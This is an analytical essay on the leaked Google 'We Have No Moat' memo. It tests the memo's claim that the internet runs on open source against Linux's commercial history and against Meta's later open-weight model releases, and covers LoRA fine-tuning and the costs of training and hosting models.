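# The "We Have No Moat" memo and its claim that the internet runs on open source

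## What the memo said about open source and the internet

In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published an internal Google document about competition in artificial intelligence on 4 May 2023 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The document's author, a Google software engineer, argued that freely available language models (programs that learn from a very large body of text to produce text of their own) would outdo those of Google and of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One of the engineer's reasons was a short appeal to history: "The modern internet runs on open source for a reason." Open source is software whose source code anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence.

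The sentence appears under the heading "Directly Competing With Open Source Is a Losing Proposition", just after the engineer's remark that Google "should not expect to be able to catch up" with open source. Earlier in the memo, however, he wrote that Google's models "still hold a slight edge" in quality. The two statements are consistent only if the race is about speed and cost. He wrote that outside developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that they were doing them in weeks, while Google needed months.

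He then listed the advantages that Google could not copy. Research institutions worldwide build on one another's work and try many more ideas than one company can. Individuals can ignore licence terms that a corporation has to respect. People who make a model for their own hobby know what they want from it. None of these advantages is about the internet, and the memo does not explain how open source came to run it, so the claim relies on what the reader already believes.

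### How the document became public

*'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report that Fortune carried, named the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. He had posted the document on an internal Google system in early April, and colleagues shared it thousands of times, according to the report's unnamed source. An anonymous person later put it on a public Discord server and gave SemiAnalysis permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they had verified its authenticity, that it was one employee's opinion, and that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it.

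The early April date does not quite fit the text, because the memo ends with a timeline of recent events whose last entry is for 15 April. But Sernau's phrase "barely a month later", counted from the beginning of March, fits early April well. He may have added entries after first posting the document.

Google did not comment at the time. In July 2023 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, discussed the memo on a Verge podcast, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023). He thought it was real, said he had not read it in detail, and disagreed with its conclusions. He pointed to the breakthroughs Google and DeepMind had made over the previous decade and said he would bet on more. He also worried that people with bad intentions could reconfigure powerful systems once they were openly available. Neither point answers the memo's argument about cost. New breakthroughs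 would also help Google less if it could not keep its technology secret. Sernau argued that it could not, because its researchers regularly left for other companies, and he assumed those companies knew everything Google knew.

### What counted as open

A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, traced the word to the investor Warren Buffett, who compared good businesses to castles. A moat can be scale that lowers costs, a patent, a high cost of entry or a well-known brand. Sernau wrote almost entirely about technology and the cost of entry, and a company that lost both advantages might still have its brand.

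His use of "open source" was loose as well. He mostly meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, usually without the training data or the full training code. Users can reach closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, only through the owner's product or paid interface. Meta did not intend LLaMA, the most important open-weight model in the memo, to be open even in this sense. It published the code in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, and according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Koala* page, Meta has not disclosed LLaMA's training data anywhere.

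A good part of the "open source" that was beating Google consisted of models that companies couldn't use in products under the licence and outsiders couldn't have rebuilt from scratch. Sernau knew about the licence. He expected truly open models to improve, and thought "personal use" would give individuals enough legal cover in the meantime, since prosecuting them all would be impractical. His argument is fair for hobbyists but less useful to a business that wants to stop paying Google.

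### From a leaked model to the defeat of large ones

The memo's argument starts with the leak of LLaMA, which Sernau considered the first really capable base model available to the public. A base model is one that is expensive to train and that others then adapt. LLaMA came in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, small by Google's standards. By 12 March a developer had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Six days later another had it running at a practical speed on a MacBook.

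Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, to change its behaviour or add a skill. It ordinarily adjusts every parameter, which takes a great deal of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, introduced a method that needs less memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and learns a compact correction to them.

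The weights in one layer of a model might form a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the layer can use W + BA. B and A together have only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 values to train, which is 256 times fewer. These sizes are realistic; *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also uses 4,096 and 8 in its illustration.

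The 8 is the rank of the correction, roughly the number of independent directions in which it can push the layer's output. Hu and colleagues expected that adapting a model to a task would need few such directions, and their tests supported this. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better on the models they tried. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000, partly because they applied it to only some of the matrices. The file that stores an adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The smaller file is easy to share, but using it still requires the 350-gigabyte original.

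In March 2023 a programmer, Eric Wang, applied LoRA to LLaMA and fine-tuned it within hours on one consumer graphics card. Sernau based his third step, shared improvement, on this. He argued that fine-tunings stack, so one person can teach the model to follow instructions and others can add dialogue or the use of tools. Each correction has a low rank, he noted, but their sum need not have one. He is right that ranks can add up, and 512 corrections of rank 8 could in principle amount to an unrestricted change of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. This shows only that the combined corrections could be as general as full retraining. It would take experiments to find out whether later contributions improve the model or spoil what earlier ones achieved, and the memo reports none. The sharing did take off, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public supply of LoRA modules,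 which people use to adapt models to particular tasks.

The last step in Sernau's argument was that small models would overtake large ones. Updating a small model cost about $100 and took less than a day, so the accumulated gains would soon outweigh the disadvantage of starting small. A company that trained a giant model from scratch would throw away all the improvements made to the previous one. He cited image generation as a precedent, because the openly available Stable Diffusion had attracted products, marketplaces and user interfaces that OpenAI's closed DALL-E had not. He added that it "remains to be seen" whether language models would go the same way.

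The memo's argument depends mostly on this step, which requires that cheap fine-tuning can give a small model the knowledge and skill of a large one. LoRA makes it cheap to train a correction to the pretrained weights W, but someone still has to pay to train W itself.

### The evidence of spring 2023

Sernau's main evidence was Vicuna, a chatbot from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how the team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The training cost about $300. The team then asked several chatbots 80 questions and had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, score the answers. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's and almost equal to Bard's.

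The memo included a chart of these scores. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes it as showing LLaMA at 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca (an earlier fine-tuned version from Stanford) at 76%, and Vicuna at 92%, with labels that put the models two weeks and then one week apart. The one-week gap is wrong because Sernau dated Vicuna to 19 March. Its announcement is dated 30 March, which is still only 17 days after Alpaca.

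The memo's author doubted Vicuna's scores, calling the evaluation method "suspect" and putting "parity" with Bard in quotation marks. The Vicuna team described its own test as "fun and non-scientific". The $300 spent on fine-tuning paid for eight processors for one day, or 192 processor-hours. Meta had used 135,000 processor-hours, about 700 times as many, to train the underlying LLaMA model. The memo seems to compare the cost of fine-tuning with the $10 million cost of a whole model, which omits most of the total cost, which was for training LLaMA.

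Koala, which researchers at Berkeley released on 3 April, was one of two other projects that used human judges. It cost $100 to train, and in more than half of the comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau headed this entry "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference", though he acknowledged in it that ChatGPT had a slight edge. But the researchers' own announcement, republished as AIhub's *koala a dialogue model for academic research* (2023), described Koala as a research prototype with major shortcomings in content, safety and reliability.

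Open Assistant, the last entry in the timeline, came closest to a tie with ChatGPT, with raters preferring it 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. According to heise online's *OpenAssistant*, the figure belongs to a version built on Pythia-12B, a base model with a permissive licence, and raters probably preferred it partly because it refused fewer requests. Open Assistant fell further behind on harder tests. In a later comparison in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), the project's own paper, a Pythia-12B version scored 0.10 on a programming test and ChatGPT's model scored 0.72.

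More than 13,500 volunteers had written and rated the conversations in Open Assistant's free dataset. Sernau took the dataset as proof that training on human feedback had become cheap and easy for small experimenters. That was true for those who downloaded the data, but the organisers closed the project that October because they could no longer justify the work of running and moderating it, as Willison (2023) relayed in *OpenAssistant is Completed*.

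Within weeks of the leak, Berkeley researchers, including some who had built Koala, tested the approach. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) cited the SemiAnalysis publication as an example of the belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of them to be as good or better.

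On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the same models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise or much time missed the errors. In answers to one technical question about machine learning, both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

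Gudibande and colleagues did find that a model trained only on the kind of questions in a particular factual test quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Cheap fine-tuning could therefore produce a good specialist, which supports Sernau's point about personal and niche models. But it did not turn a small model into a general rival to ChatGPT, which the last step of the memo's argument depends on. The results concern imitation of ChatGPT with the methods of early 2023, so they do not rule out that open-weight models would catch up through better base models, though someone would have to train those at a cost far above $100.

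### What the memo predicted

Five of Sernau's claims are definite enough to check against later events:

- People will not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones are comparable in quality.
- In the long run large models lose to small ones that developers can improve quickly.
- Google cannot catch up with open source.
- Open alternatives will eventually eclipse OpenAI, "unless they change their stance" and become more open.
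- Meta is the "one clear winner", because outsiders improve its architecture for nothing and it can put their work into its products.

The memo's claim about Meta is the easiest to test because it names a company and a mechanism. The claim about paying customers is harder to test because it applies only when free models are "comparable", so if people keep paying, a defender can always reply that the free models were not yet good enough. The claims that use "in the long run" and "eventually" are also hard to test because they set no date.

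The sentence about the internet could support this list in two ways. It may mean that open source is very widely used, so that much of the internet's machinery runs on code anyone can copy. Or it may mean that companies selling closed products against open source lose. Sernau needed the claim about losing, because he was advising Google on whether to compete. Most readers will accept without argument that open source is widely used, but that doesn't show that closed products lose, because a firm can run its servers on free software and charge for everything it does with them.

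His own examples support this. The open-source projects he named were Google's Chrome and Android, which he cited to show how much a company gains by owning the platform others build on. He named no seller of closed internet software that open source had driven out of the market. His closest example was DALL-E, which he called "increasingly irrelevant" compared with Stable Diffusion, but he was judging cultural impact and gave no sales figures.

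## Linux and the companies that kept selling software

When people say that the internet runs on open source, they usually have Linux in mind. Linux is an operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs use it. Linus Torvalds began writing it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki, and by late 2017 more than 15,000 developers had contributed, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers*. Anyone may copy it for free. Several large companies have sold competing operating systems for decades, so Linux is a good test of Sernau's claim that competing with open source is a losing proposition.

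### Where the internet runs on Linux

The premise holds for web servers. According to W3Techs' *Usage statistics of Linux for websites* (2026), Linux ran 61.7% of the websites whose operating system the surveyors could identify on 23 July 2026. Unix-like systems as a whole, including Linux, ran 91.9%, leaving about 8% for Windows and everything else. The surveyors probably could not tell which kind of Unix many of the other Unix-like sites used, so Linux's true share is likely higher. In 2017 the Linux Foundation put Linux's share of work in the public cloud (computers that companies rent over the internet) at 90%, though the foundation exists to promote Linux and the figure is old.

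According to Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*, Android, which is built on the core of Linux, ran on 69.17% of mobile devices in September 2026, and Apple's closed iOS ran on 30.81%. On desktop computers, Linux had 4.54%, up from roughly 1.6% in 2019, while Windows had 76.36% and Apple about 16.8%.

These figures come from the analytics company StatCounter, which counts page views rather than devices. In the summer of 2026, its data put Linux above 10% of desktops in North America, which caused some excitement. Windows Latest (2026) compared this with data from the internet company Cloudflare, which can separate people from bots. In Cloudflare's data, Linux averaged 16% of North American desktop traffic with bots included, but about 4.7% without them. Many of those bots presumably run on servers, so the apparent growth of Linux on the desktop partly reflected how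 many servers run it.

Even on a Linux machine, the web server software may be closed source. Among websites on Linux, W3Techs (2026) found on 1 July that 43.9% used Nginx, which is open source. Another 24.1% used LiteSpeed, whose maker sells a paid edition alongside a free one, and 20.0% used Cloudflare's own server, which customers get only as a service. The code for the websites themselves is often private too, including that of Google's search engine. Sernau's sentence is therefore right about the infrastructure users never see, but much less accurate about what they see on screen and the services they pay for.

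### The companies that lost

Linux did ruin some businesses. Sun Microsystems sold servers and workstations that ran Solaris, its own version of Unix. Customers found that Linux on cheap machines with Intel chips could do much of the same work. Sun had been one of the great successes of the 1990s internet boom, but in 2010 the database company Oracle bought it for about $7.4 billion.

Linux completely replaced Unix on the world's fastest supercomputers. Unix once ran 96% of the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines. *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run* (Hemsoth, 2013) reported that Linux had reached about the same share by June 2013, and that the change took nearly a decade. By November 2017 Linux ran all 500. The machine that led the list in November 2026, China's LineShine, runs Kylin OS (TOP500, 2026), a Chinese version of Linux. However, supercomputer buyers are unusually well placed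 to switch, because they employ experts, write much of their own software and have little need for a wide choice of ready-made programs.

Sun is also an awkward precedent for Sernau's advice that Google open up and take the lead in the open-source community. Sun released most of the Solaris code in 2005 and began doing the same with Java, its programming language, a year later, but neither step reversed its decline. Other companies that sold their own Unix, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, fared better because they sold more than Unix and the machines it ran on.

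### Why IBM paid for a free operating system

IBM put $1 billion into Linux in 2001, although it already sold its own Unix. By 2012 it had more than 600 developers working on over 100 open-source projects. In *Laws of Tech*, Gwern quotes a 2002 essay by Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft programmer, that explained why a company would invest in open-source software.

Two products are complements when people buy or use them together, like cars and petrol. A lower price for one raises demand for the other. Spolsky argued that a smart company tries to make its product's complements as cheap as possible. IBM was becoming a consulting company at the time. Its consultants installed and adapted large business systems, so the money a client saved on software could go to IBM for consulting.

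A hypothetical example shows how the investment could pay off. Suppose a bank will spend at most $10 million on hardware, an operating system and consultants. If the operating system costs $2 million, IBM can charge no more than $8 million for the hardware and consultants, but if it is free, IBM can charge up to $10 million. Five hundred such contracts would bring in an extra $1 billion, as much as IBM put into Linux in 2001.

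That calculation assumes IBM keeps the whole saving. Its rivals also get Linux for free, and if they can offer the same consulting, competition will return most of the $2 million to the bank. Paying to make a complement cheap works for a company that sells something else its rivals cannot easily match.

IBM had already seen a software company benefit from falling hardware prices. In the early 1980s it licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, which made sure the licence was not exclusive. Other manufacturers cloned IBM's machine and bought the same operating system. Prices and profits on PCs fell, more people bought them, and Microsoft made a sale with each one.

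Spolsky thought Sun was undermining its own business. Its support for free software helped make software cheap, and Java, which let one program run on computers from different manufacturers, helped make hardware cheap too, though Sun's business was hardware. He asked how Sun would make money once both were cheap, eight years before Oracle completed its purchase of the company.

The strategy can also work against a competitor without saving the company that pays for it. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, open-source software for displaying windows on Unix machines, because it feared that Sun's system would become the standard. Gwern takes this example from the open-source advocate Eric Raymond. X did become the standard, but DEC's rival Compaq bought DEC in 1998.

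### Red Hat and the cloud companies

Red Hat came closest to making a large business out of Linux itself. It sold subscriptions to a tested version of Linux, with years of security fixes and phone support when a server failed. Banks and governments paid for this even though they could have used nearly the same code for free. IBM bought Red Hat in 2019 for about $34 billion.

Red Hat has always had users who took its code without paying for a subscription. In July 2026, W3Techs detected Red Hat's own version of Linux on 0.1% of Linux websites and CentOS, which began as a free copy of it, on 1.3%. These numbers are weak evidence, because W3Techs could not identify the version on 76.7% of the sites, and many of Red Hat's customers use it on internal systems that web surveys don't reach. But the company clearly saw unpaid use as a problem. In June 2023, the month after the memo appeared, it stopped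 publishing the exact source code of its main product and gave it only to customers and partners.

Cloud companies found a bigger business in renting out machines with the free software already installed. Microsoft also rents out these machines by the hour, including to customers who would never pay it for Linux itself. More of the virtual computers in its Azure cloud run Linux than Windows, and Eagle, a supercomputer it built there, also runs Linux.

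Around 1 December 2025, a Hacker News user, teleforce, applied this history to AI. When another user asked how Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would make money if open models became competitive with theirs, teleforce accepted that nobody had a moat but replied that selling models as a service could still be hugely profitable. The example was Amazon, whose customers pay large sums for a service that works like MongoDB, a popular database, even though they could run MongoDB themselves. teleforce added that very few companies still run their own email server, and that running a large AI model is far harder.

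A second user, Tepix, objected that a model is easy to separate from everything else a company keeps in the cloud. Customers can choose among many hosts, so profit margins will probably be thin. This is a good objection to the comparison with databases. Moving a database is expensive because it holds the company's records and other programs depend on it. Switching to another host that runs the same model is much easier.

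The MongoDB case is also less one-sided than teleforce made it sound. In 2018 MongoDB changed its database's licence to require anyone selling it as a service to publish the code for the whole service. Amazon then wrote its own database that uses MongoDB's programming interface. MongoDB also built up a hosted service, which now brings in most of its revenue, so both companies make money by running database software for other people.

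### Windows and Photoshop

Microsoft and Adobe are the hardest cases for the memo because they kept selling closed products that compete directly with free ones. In its response to the memo, The Economist granted that the internet runs on open source but pointed to Windows and Photoshop. Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, has competed with the free, open-source GIMP since 1996. Windows has competed with Linux for even longer, and Microsoft puts the number of PCs running Windows 11 at 1.6 billion, according to Windows Latest.

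Sernau's claim covered only free products of comparable quality. Linux is comparable to Windows in engineering, since it runs most of the world's servers. But people who buy a PC also care whether their programs, files and games will work on it, and whether they have to install anything. Most PCs come with Windows already installed, as Windows Latest points out, while owners have to choose Linux themselves. Professionals who use Photoshop also get Photoshop files from colleagues that they need to open. Most customers won't regard a free rival as comparable until it matches the paid product in these ways as well as in technical quality.

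Galov puts Microsoft's total revenue for its 2026 financial year at $331.8 billion. IBM bought all of Red Hat for $34 billion, which is about five weeks of that revenue. The comparison overstates closed software's advantage, because the two sums are seven years apart and Microsoft's revenue includes its cloud business, which rents out Linux. Even so, the gap is very large for two companies that both depended on operating systems.

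### Google's own examples

Chrome and Android, which Sernau held up as models for what Google should do with AI, are complements in Spolsky's sense. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and Gwern argues that it funds so many free projects because cheaper and easier web browsing gives it more chances to show people adverts. Android also earns Google a share of what people spend in its app store. Gwern notes that when Epic Games kept Fortnite out of the store in 2018, Epic saved more than $50 million a year.

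Google controls Android even though its core code is open. Phone makers need a licence from Google to include its app store and its other apps. Anyone may build a rival system from the code, but outside China few people use one, for much the same reason that few people put Linux on a PC.

On LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, a reader called ekj wrote on 7 May 2023 in *Comments on "Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" (SemiAnalysis)* (2023) that Sernau was right about people's unwillingness to pay when similarly good free tools exist. "Nobody can make money selling web-browsers either", ekj added, and browsers are no less useful for that. This is true now, but Netscape earned money from business licences for its browser in the 1990s. Microsoft ended that by making Internet Explorer free for everyone, which it could afford because it sold Windows. Browsers therefore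 support Sernau's claim that free products can destroy a market, but they also show that a company may do this deliberately to protect a related market where it makes its money.

*Why Open Source?*, Google's guidance on when to release its software, describes open source as a good investment and "not an act of charity". The guidance was last updated in June 2025, and the Justice Department included it among the exhibits in its antitrust case over Google's advertising business. One example in the guidance is Kubernetes, software for managing programs across many servers, which Google released and which also runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Google writes that releasing Kubernetes made it easier for customers to switch between clouds. Google's cloud business is smaller than either of theirs, so it had more to gain than to lose from easier switching.

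The guidance ends with reasons to keep code closed. The "number one reason" is that a project contains the company's "secret sauce" or sensitive data, because releasing it could cause security problems or erode a competitive advantage. Sernau had written that Google had no secret sauce in language models. If he was right, Google's main reason for keeping them closed does not apply, and his advice to publish some of them follows from the company's own policy. Otherwise, Chrome and Android are poor precedents, because Google gave them away to bring people to its search engine, which it has never given away.

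Chris Ré, a Stanford computer scientist whose group had helped build several open models, replied to the memo the next day. In a post for Hazy Research (2023), he welcomed a "Linux moment" in AI and agreed that the technical moats were eroding, but he expected the moats of business and resources to last. He cited search as evidence, saying that he used ChatGPT regularly but knew few people who searched with Bing, even though Microsoft had added OpenAI's technology to it three months earlier. He thought power would lie with whoever could deliver what people wanted, and that owning the model would not be enough.

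Ré also gave the example of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, which looked unbeatable when it came out but later lost researchers to Meta's PyTorch. He credited PyTorch's openness and its developers' attention to users. But TensorFlow was also open source, and neither company was selling the software, so the episode is better evidence about how to treat outside developers than about whether open products beat closed ones.

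### What users gain and what sellers earn

On the day the memo came out, The Next Platform, a publication about large-scale computing, predicted that open models would challenge closed ones "not for the money, but for the LLM application work". Open-source software already shows that software can be widely used without bringing in matching revenue. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimated that rewriting all the widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion. It put the cost at $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much, if every company that uses a package had to write its own version.

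The Decoder compares this $8.8 trillion with the roughly $3.4 trillion the world spent on software in 2020. The total is $12.2 trillion, about three and a half times what companies spent, which matches the researchers' estimate of how much more companies would need to spend if open source did not exist.

The $8.8 trillion is best read as a generous upper estimate of what users save, not as revenue that anyone failed to collect. If Linux vanished, most of the thousands of companies that use it would buy an operating system from Microsoft or a successor to Sun, for far less than it would cost to write their own. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on the study made a similar point, calling open source "plumbing" for which there are always alternatives. Even a small fraction of the $8.8 trillion would still be far more than Red Hat ever earned, and most of the benefit went to companies that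 use the software to sell something else.

The researchers also found that 5% of open-source developers create 96% of the value to users, according to the abstract that Willison (2024) quotes. This fits poorly with Sernau's picture of a whole planet working for nothing. Many people who write open-source code are paid a salary to do it. By Google's own count, more than 9% of Alphabet's full-time employees contributed to public projects in 2019, and over three quarters of the GitHub projects they proposed changes to belonged to somebody else.

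## Llama and the differences between a language model and Linux

The history of Linux is a guide to AI only if people can build and maintain a language model much as they do Linux. Meta's Llama is the natural model to check because the memo's argument rested on the first version, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later compared Llama with Linux.

### From the leak to Zuckerberg's letter

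In May 2023 it was unclear whether Meta wanted outsiders to build products on LLaMA. In Latent Space's *No Moat*, a discussion recorded on the day the memo came out, the programmer Simon Willison said that someone in machine-learning research at Meta had told him a commercial licence would probably never happen. Less than three months later, Meta released Llama 2 with a commercial licence. It was free for almost everyone, but it had two conditions that an open-source licence could not include. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a rival model.

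On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models. That day Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that the big technology companies had each once developed their own closed version of Unix. He said Linux overtook these versions, at first because it was cheaper and developers could freely change its code, and later because it became more advanced and secure. He expected AI to develop the same way, and Llama to become the most advanced model in the industry from 2025.

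Mark Zuckerberg's explanation of why Meta could afford to give Llama away follows Spolsky's reasoning about complements. Meta did not sell access to models, so giving them away cost it no revenue. Zuckerberg also resented Apple's limits on what Meta's apps could do on iPhones, and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

### What Meta has released since

The prediction for 2025 failed. Meta released two Llama 4 models that April, which were received coolly, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, without releasing it. In July Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might cut back on open releases. In April 2026 Meta launched a new family of models, announced in *Introducing Muse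 Spark*, and kept the weights private.

Meta partly reversed course four months later. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and runs on one consumer graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the model was released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. On 15 October Meta released the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) limits its claim to American models, and Chinese models do beat it at coding.

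Muse Spark Open was not Meta's best model either. It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, from August. Meta had since launched version 1.3 and would not say whether it would release that version's weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder and a larger version, which it called its most capable models yet, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Three days later, Meta could call Muse Spark Open the best American open-weight model only because it had not released Muse Wonder's weights.

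The licence is also more restrictive than Linux's. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers can adapt the model or ship it inside their own software for free. But a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. MongoDB changed its licence in 2018 to target the same kind of company. Nobody can require such an agreement for Linux, and if one sponsor leaves, the others can keep developing the same code.

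Meta decides what to release separately for each model. It can't take back what it has already released, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. Users of Muse Spark Open can therefore keep it permanently, but they have no right to its successor.

### Weights and source code

A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can locate the lines responsible, change them and compile the program again, which translates the source code into a form the computer can run. Llama's weights are closer to the compiled program. The largest Llama 3.1 model consists of 405 billion numbers, and nobody can look up which of them are responsible for a wrong date or a bad programming habit. The closest thing it has to source code is the code that ran its training and the text it was trained on, about 15 trillion tokens that Meta has not published.

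The first LLaMA was a partial exception because Meta's paper listed the model's main data sources. A project called RedPajama used the list to assemble a 2.7-terabyte copy of the training data, which Willison pointed out was small enough to fit on a laptop. But a developer who has the text still has to pay for a new training run.

Weights are easier to modify than a compiled program because fine-tuning works on them directly, but fine-tuning is much less precise than editing code. A programmer can usually confine a change to one part of Linux and check that the rest still works. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that even adding new training data from similar sources can abruptly change a model's internal workings in ways nobody can anticipate. Downloaded weights do stay unchanged, as a downloaded copy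 of Linux does, and the paper describes this as an advantage. By contrast, researchers can no longer use the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that a 2023 study compared.

### Why outside improvements are hard to merge

Linux's maintainers merge thousands of people's changes into one version. Sernau expected LoRA corrections to accumulate in a similar way, but contributors usually train theirs separately on the original weights. Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 1 and ought to give it 2. If two people each train a correction that adds 1, anyone who installs both gets a score of 3. When two changes to Linux clash, a maintainer can read them and see why, but LoRA corrections are tables of numbers, so someone has to test the combined model to find the problem.

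In the Latent Space discussion, Willison explained that people build LoRAs for one exact version of a model, and that retraining the model makes them invalid. A LoRA built for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA will load into the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without an error, because the two models' matrices have the same shape. But Meta trained Llama 2 from scratch, so the same position in a matrix may do something unrelated in the new model. Meta changed the size of several matrices in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, so many older LoRAs do not fit it.

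Willison thought this favoured open models. He reasoned that a company that retrained every three months would keep losing its LoRAs, while a five-year-old open model with LoRAs from all over the world might outperform the newest closed one. That would have required people to keep using an old base model, and they had little reason to. Meta replaced LLaMA within five months and Llama 2 nine months later. On Meta's own tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

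The software around the models did accumulate improvements. Georgi Gerganov's program for running LLaMA on a MacBook, which the memo lists in its timeline, grew into llama.cpp, one of the programs that can now run Muse Spark Open. Contributors can read, edit and merge its code as in any ordinary open-source project, and it remains useful when the base model changes.

### The cost of a new base model

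Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $61.7 million, enough to pay for about 617,000 of the $100 updates that Sernau described. The estimate excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, and because it is for 2024, it is a poor guide to the cost of a leading model today.

Linux has cost far more than that in total, but thousands of people and companies have paid for it in small pieces over decades, using each version as it came out. A volunteer can fix something in Linux in a free evening, but a training run is much harder to divide into small contributions. Meta used up to about 16,000 processors at once for Llama 3.1, and even with that many, 30.84 million processor-hours take about 80 days.

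In August 2023, SemiAnalysis built its own argument around this shortage of processors. It divided the industry into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor", after the processors that train and run these models. It counted Meta among the rich and startups and open-source researchers among the poor, who it thought were wasting their effort on fine-tuning small models to climb public rankings. Llama's history mostly supports this view, because outsiders improved each version but Meta's processors were needed to produce the next one.

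### The cost of every answer

Someone who owns a computer can run Linux on it for years at little extra cost. Running a language model requires a large calculation for every token, and a big model needs expensive hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s, so Meta also offered a compressed version that fits on one server.

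Most users pay a hosting company instead. On 16 October 2026, the day after Muse Spark Open came out, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. A programming job in which the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $3.35 ($2.50 for input and $0.85 for output), and the user would pay again for the next job.

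Alessio Fanelli, a host of the Latent Space podcast, concluded in 2023 that much of the moat was "having the GPUs to actually serve these models". He also said that hosting a model has little value in itself. Both can be true while GPUs are scarce, because their owners can charge a high price for hosting even though it is otherwise easy to copy. Once enough companies have GPUs, competition should bring the price down, as Tepix argued on Hacker News. The five identical prices may already reflect that competition, but so soon after the launch they could also reflect the hosts' agreements with Meta.

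People with enough money can avoid the hosts by running a model on their own computers. Meta ran Muse Spark Open on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory in total. At one byte per parameter, the machines must read 42 gigabytes of weights for each token, and each can read 1.2 terabytes a second. If they take turns, one user gets at most about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person, but a company with a million customers needs a data centre.

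### Who gains power from open models

Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had repeatedly said that closed models would always outperform open ones because a closed company can "wrap" an open model, adding its own data and methods to whatever is public, while open developers get nothing back. "Always" is too strong, since Llama 2's licence stopped the largest companies from using the model without permission, though they could still copy any method that outsiders published. Linux's licence gives more protection, because anyone who distributes a modified version has to publish the changes. Meta's Llama licences did not require this of people who fine-tuned the models.

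Mostaque's argument is about quality, so it does not show who will make money. Customers may decide that a slightly better closed model is not worth the extra cost.

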